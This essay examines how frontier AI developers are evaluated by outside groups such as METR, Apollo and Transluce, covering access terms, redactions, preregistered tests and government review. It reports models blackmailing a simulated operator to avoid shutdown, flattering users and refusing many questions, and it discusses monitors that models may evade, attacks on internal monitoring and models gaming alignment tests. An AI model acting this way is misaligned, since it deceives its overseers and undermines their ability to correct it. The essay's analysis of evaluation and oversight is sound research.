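Leading nonprofits already avoid the most direct conflict of interest by refusing payment from the companies they assess. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But donors can have interests too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces ties between the Forum's members and the AI industry through wealthy donors, their foundations and people who have moved between the two. Bak-Coleman also says that AEF-1 allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

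Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR's staff would often fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

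These are good reasons to want other funding and other evaluators, but they are weak evidence that METR's findings are biased, since METR severely criticised Anthropic's February risk report. A levy could pay for evaluators from outside this small community, though it wouldn't change anyone's friendships.

Evaluators also need computing power, which developers now often supply free. If a levy covered only salaries, a developer could still restrict a study by limiting the number of runs. If the money is public, a government that dislikes a finding can cut the budget. It can also stop the reports, as the Trump administration reportedly did with its own testing body.

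### The conditions of September 2026

A third approach leaves the developer free to choose its evaluators but sets minimum terms for their work. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on September 18, six days after Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell as well as staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all in a personal capacity.

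The signatories set five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the company and control their own text. Companies should admit several organisations and let them report where they disagree. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms, and be able to reach the company's board directly. They should be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. They should also have the same access as a senior employee doing comparable risk work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

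Anthropic came closest to these conditions in its October agreement with METR. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026) quotes many of the terms. OpenAI's terms for Apollo and Transluce, which Mowshowitz and Transluce describe, are tighter.

| Condition | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for Apollo and Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Access like a senior employee's | Company laptops, offices and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use | Selected models and records |
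| Candid talks with staff | Staff encouraged to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can talk freely only to approved staff |
| Control of the text | No veto for Anthropic | Transluce has editorial control, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Narrow grounds for redaction | Categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | OpenAI can request cuts to non-public information; for Apollo, not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
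| Openness about redactions | METR can say whether it thinks a cut was justified | Both can explain how cuts affected their conclusions |

Anthropic's terms look good as written, but the company had broader redaction rights over the assessment of research speed that METR published three weeks later. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic removed don't obviously fit any of the narrow categories that Сизов's report mentions. METR's next assessment should show whether the new terms make a difference.

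The September conditions might not have prevented those redactions either. They allow a company to protect "critical interests in intellectual property", and Anthropic could say its redactions did that. Giving an independent person the power to overrule redactions would help more than improving the list of permitted reasons for them.

OpenAI partly meets the condition about boards, since Transluce can go directly to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee belongs to the organisation being assessed.

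Protection against retaliation is the hardest condition to meet by contract. A developer can promise not to sue, but it can hardly promise to invite every critic back forever. Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A law could change that. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by the campaign group Secure AI Now, calls on Congress to require assessments like METR's early 2026 report on four developers. The companies could not veto the public version of that report, but they could withdraw without anyone knowing. Congress would have to remove at least that right.

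### METR's proposal on loss of control

Good access does not tell an evaluator what to look for. In a proposal titled *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR sets out three subjects that it thinks the public needs more evidence about:

- Alignment: what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.
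- Control: whether agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- Acceleration: how much AI is speeding up the growth of the developer's own capabilities.

The subjects depend on one another. Suppose a developer's monitors catch 60 incidents of misbehaviour one month and 6 the next, after the models have had more training. Either the models behave better or they have learned to misbehave in ways the monitors miss. To find out, an evaluator could plant 50 examples of misbehaviour and count how many the monitors catch. If the monitors catch 30 (60%), the 6 detected incidents suggest about 10 in total, but if they catch only 3 (6%), the total is more like 100. This estimate assumes that real misbehaviour is as easy to catch as the planted kind, which is doubtful if a model is trying to hide it. Acceleration matters because a reassuring result goes out of date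 sooner if the models are improving quickly.

Developers have accepted parts of this. On alignment, OpenAI has agreed to let METR sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from its largest reinforcement learning run. On control, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and reported several new weaknesses in October. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March and also found weaknesses. On acceleration, Anthropic has allowed the most thorough study but also redacted the most.

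If all developers accepted the whole proposal, they would no longer decide which questions an assessment covers, but they would still supply nearly all the evidence. METR would also gain much influence, since it wrote the questions and offers to help answer them. It would be better if a government or a wider group of researchers adopted the questions and other organisations did some of the assessments.

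### Registering tests in advance

Drug companies have to fix their trial methods and register them, and AI developers could do the same with tests. Before a run, the developer would file the checkpoint, tasks, elicitation method, number of attempts, scoring rule and alarm threshold with an outside body. To protect secrets, it could file only a digital fingerprint of the plan, which doesn't reveal the contents. An inspector who later sees the plan can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has changed it.

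Registration would stop a developer from running a test several times and reporting only the lowest score, but it can't correct a noisy or badly chosen test.

Registering tests in advance would take little work compared with running them. The larger drawback is rigidity, which is why Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. Researchers also often discover that a task is broken only when a model fails it in a strange way. A sensible rule would let staff explore freely and amend a plan if they gave a reason, but would require a registered test for any result the developer cites as evidence of safety.

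A developer could cheat by trying many set-ups in private and registering one that gives a low score. An outside body could make this less useful by supplying new tasks after the developer has registered everything else.

### A duty to report every test

A complete list of tests, including abandoned ones, would let overseers ask about missing results. But it is hard to decide what counts as a test, because developers run automatic checks throughout training, and a bad result would be easy to miss among a million entries. A workable rule might require developers to list any test of a specified danger if it uses more than a set amount of computing power or if its results reach someone who decides about a release. Staff could then avoid the rule by keeping tests small and not telling managers the results, so it would need regular revision.

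The duty could also discourage testing. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a machine-written summary, METR acknowledged this in a 2025 proposal for more openness about training and internal models. METR also saw a risk of leaking competitive information, and suggested sharing some material only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. The simplest way to stop developers from avoiding tests is to require a minimum set before they can release a model.

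Somebody would also have to check that the list was complete. An embedded evaluator could do this by comparing the list with records of how the company used its computers. A cheaper option is internal audit, a team that belongs to the company but reports to the board and is independent of senior management. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that such a team could find weak risk management and give whistleblowers someone to contact, but warns that senior managers can capture it. Internal audit could make honest developers more careful, but an overseer who distrusts a company's managers shouldn't rely on it alone.

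### A full report for a government body

A developer could show the complete evidence to a few officials without revealing its secrets to rivals. The officials would read the unredacted report in a secure place and tell the public whether it supports the published conclusions. The EU's AI Office already receives more information than the public does, but in a report the developer writes. This proposal would add a right for outside evaluators to send their own full findings directly to the government.

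Such a right would have helped in Britain, where Anthropic declined to show a parliamentary committee the evidence missing from METR's assessment. In the refusal letter, White (2026) praised the company's work with the AI Security Institute. The institute already handles sensitive information about Anthropic's models, so Parliament could have asked it to read the evidence and report back. But the institute has no legal power to demand the evidence, and Anthropic might refuse the institute too.

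In March 2025 METR advised the US government to prepare for similar powers. It suggested that officials might eventually have to require both reports on large training runs and outside oversight of developers' plans for public safety and national security.

The government would need secure systems and officials who could understand the evidence. The public would have to trust them, which is difficult when the US government keeps even the outline of its own testing framework secret. A developer could still influence the officials by leaving out inconvenient studies or sending far more documents than they could read, so the duty works best alongside a list of tests that tells officials what to ask for.

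### Rivals as testers

Competing developers have the skilled staff, computing power and security that many outside evaluators lack. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and published the results in August. Each ran its internal alignment tests on the other's models, and relaxed some of the external safeguards on its own models to make this possible. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

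Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful projects, including drug production and terrorist attacks. To some degree, all the models except o3 flattered users or agreed with them too readily. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on some jailbreak tests. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions and so invented few answers, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and made more mistakes. A company could have made either group look better by counting only false answers or only refusals.

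The models are long out of date, but the exercise remains a rare case in which a developer with strong commercial reasons to find faults chose the tests. The companies left out a lot, including models that were only in internal use and GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the testing had ended. The exercise concentrated on alignment, so it did not estimate how much the models could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. OpenAI cautioned that the comparisons were not exactly like-for-like, because each company knew its own models much better.

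Rivals have mixed motives when they test each other's models. Each gains by finding a flaw, but each also knows that the other will test its models next, so they could end up going easy on each other. Commercial conflict can also interrupt access. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude because OpenAI staff had used Anthropic's coding tool ahead of the GPT-5 launch, although Anthropic said access for safety tests would continue.

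A stronger version would require a developer to give researchers at rival companies access to a model as soon as the developer's own staff began using it. Outside testing would then start during the period of internal use, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened. But this would also give competitors a powerful research tool, and smaller companies might learn more from the leading developer than it learned from them.

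### Objections

Skilled evaluators are scarce. Apollo's study at OpenAI takes six people four months, or two person-years. If a public body ordered three studies of that size a year at each of five developers, it would need about 30 full-time evaluators. At an assumed $500,000 per person, they would cost $15 million a year, a fraction of what METR raised in six months. That is manageable for a handful of developers, but finding experienced evaluators would be harder than funding them. METR and SecureBio already work with both OpenAI and Anthropic. If only two or three groups can competently assess a subject, choosing one at random changes little. Assignment would have to start with the subjects that have the most evaluators, while public money trained more people for the others.

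Security is a serious objection to giving evaluators copies of sensitive material, because every new evaluator is another possible target. METR (2026) calls its two security incidents that year near-misses. In the second, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. Evaluators add much less risk if they work in the developer's offices on the developer's computers, as METR does at Anthropic. A public body can assign evaluators to work there instead of leaving the developer to invite them.

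The immature science of AI testing is a reason to assign several evaluators with different methods and publish their disagreements, as the September signatories asked. Cotra considers it too early to talk of auditing and verification, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports similar doubts about the science. These doubts also apply to the developer's own tests, so they don't justify leaving the choice to the developer. They are a better objection to a single official test than to independent testers. A law that fixed today's best test could do real damage, because developers would keep passing it after it had stopped measuring anything useful.

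Developers might also train their models to pass a known list of tests. Cotra notes that outsiders already find it hard to tell whether a model scores well on alignment tests because it behaves better or because it was trained to game them. Evaluators can keep part of a test secret and compare the model's scores on the two parts. If a model behaves safely on 95% of the public tasks but only 70% of equally difficult secret ones, the public score overstates how safely it behaves.

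However, secret tasks don't stay secret for long. An evaluator who runs them on a developer's computers may reveal them to the developer, which is one reason *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* calls for protecting evaluators' privacy as well as developers'. An evaluator with 2,000 private tasks who uses up 200 in each assessment will have none left after assessing five developers twice. Developers could promise not to store the tasks or train on them, but outsiders would need access to the training data to check.
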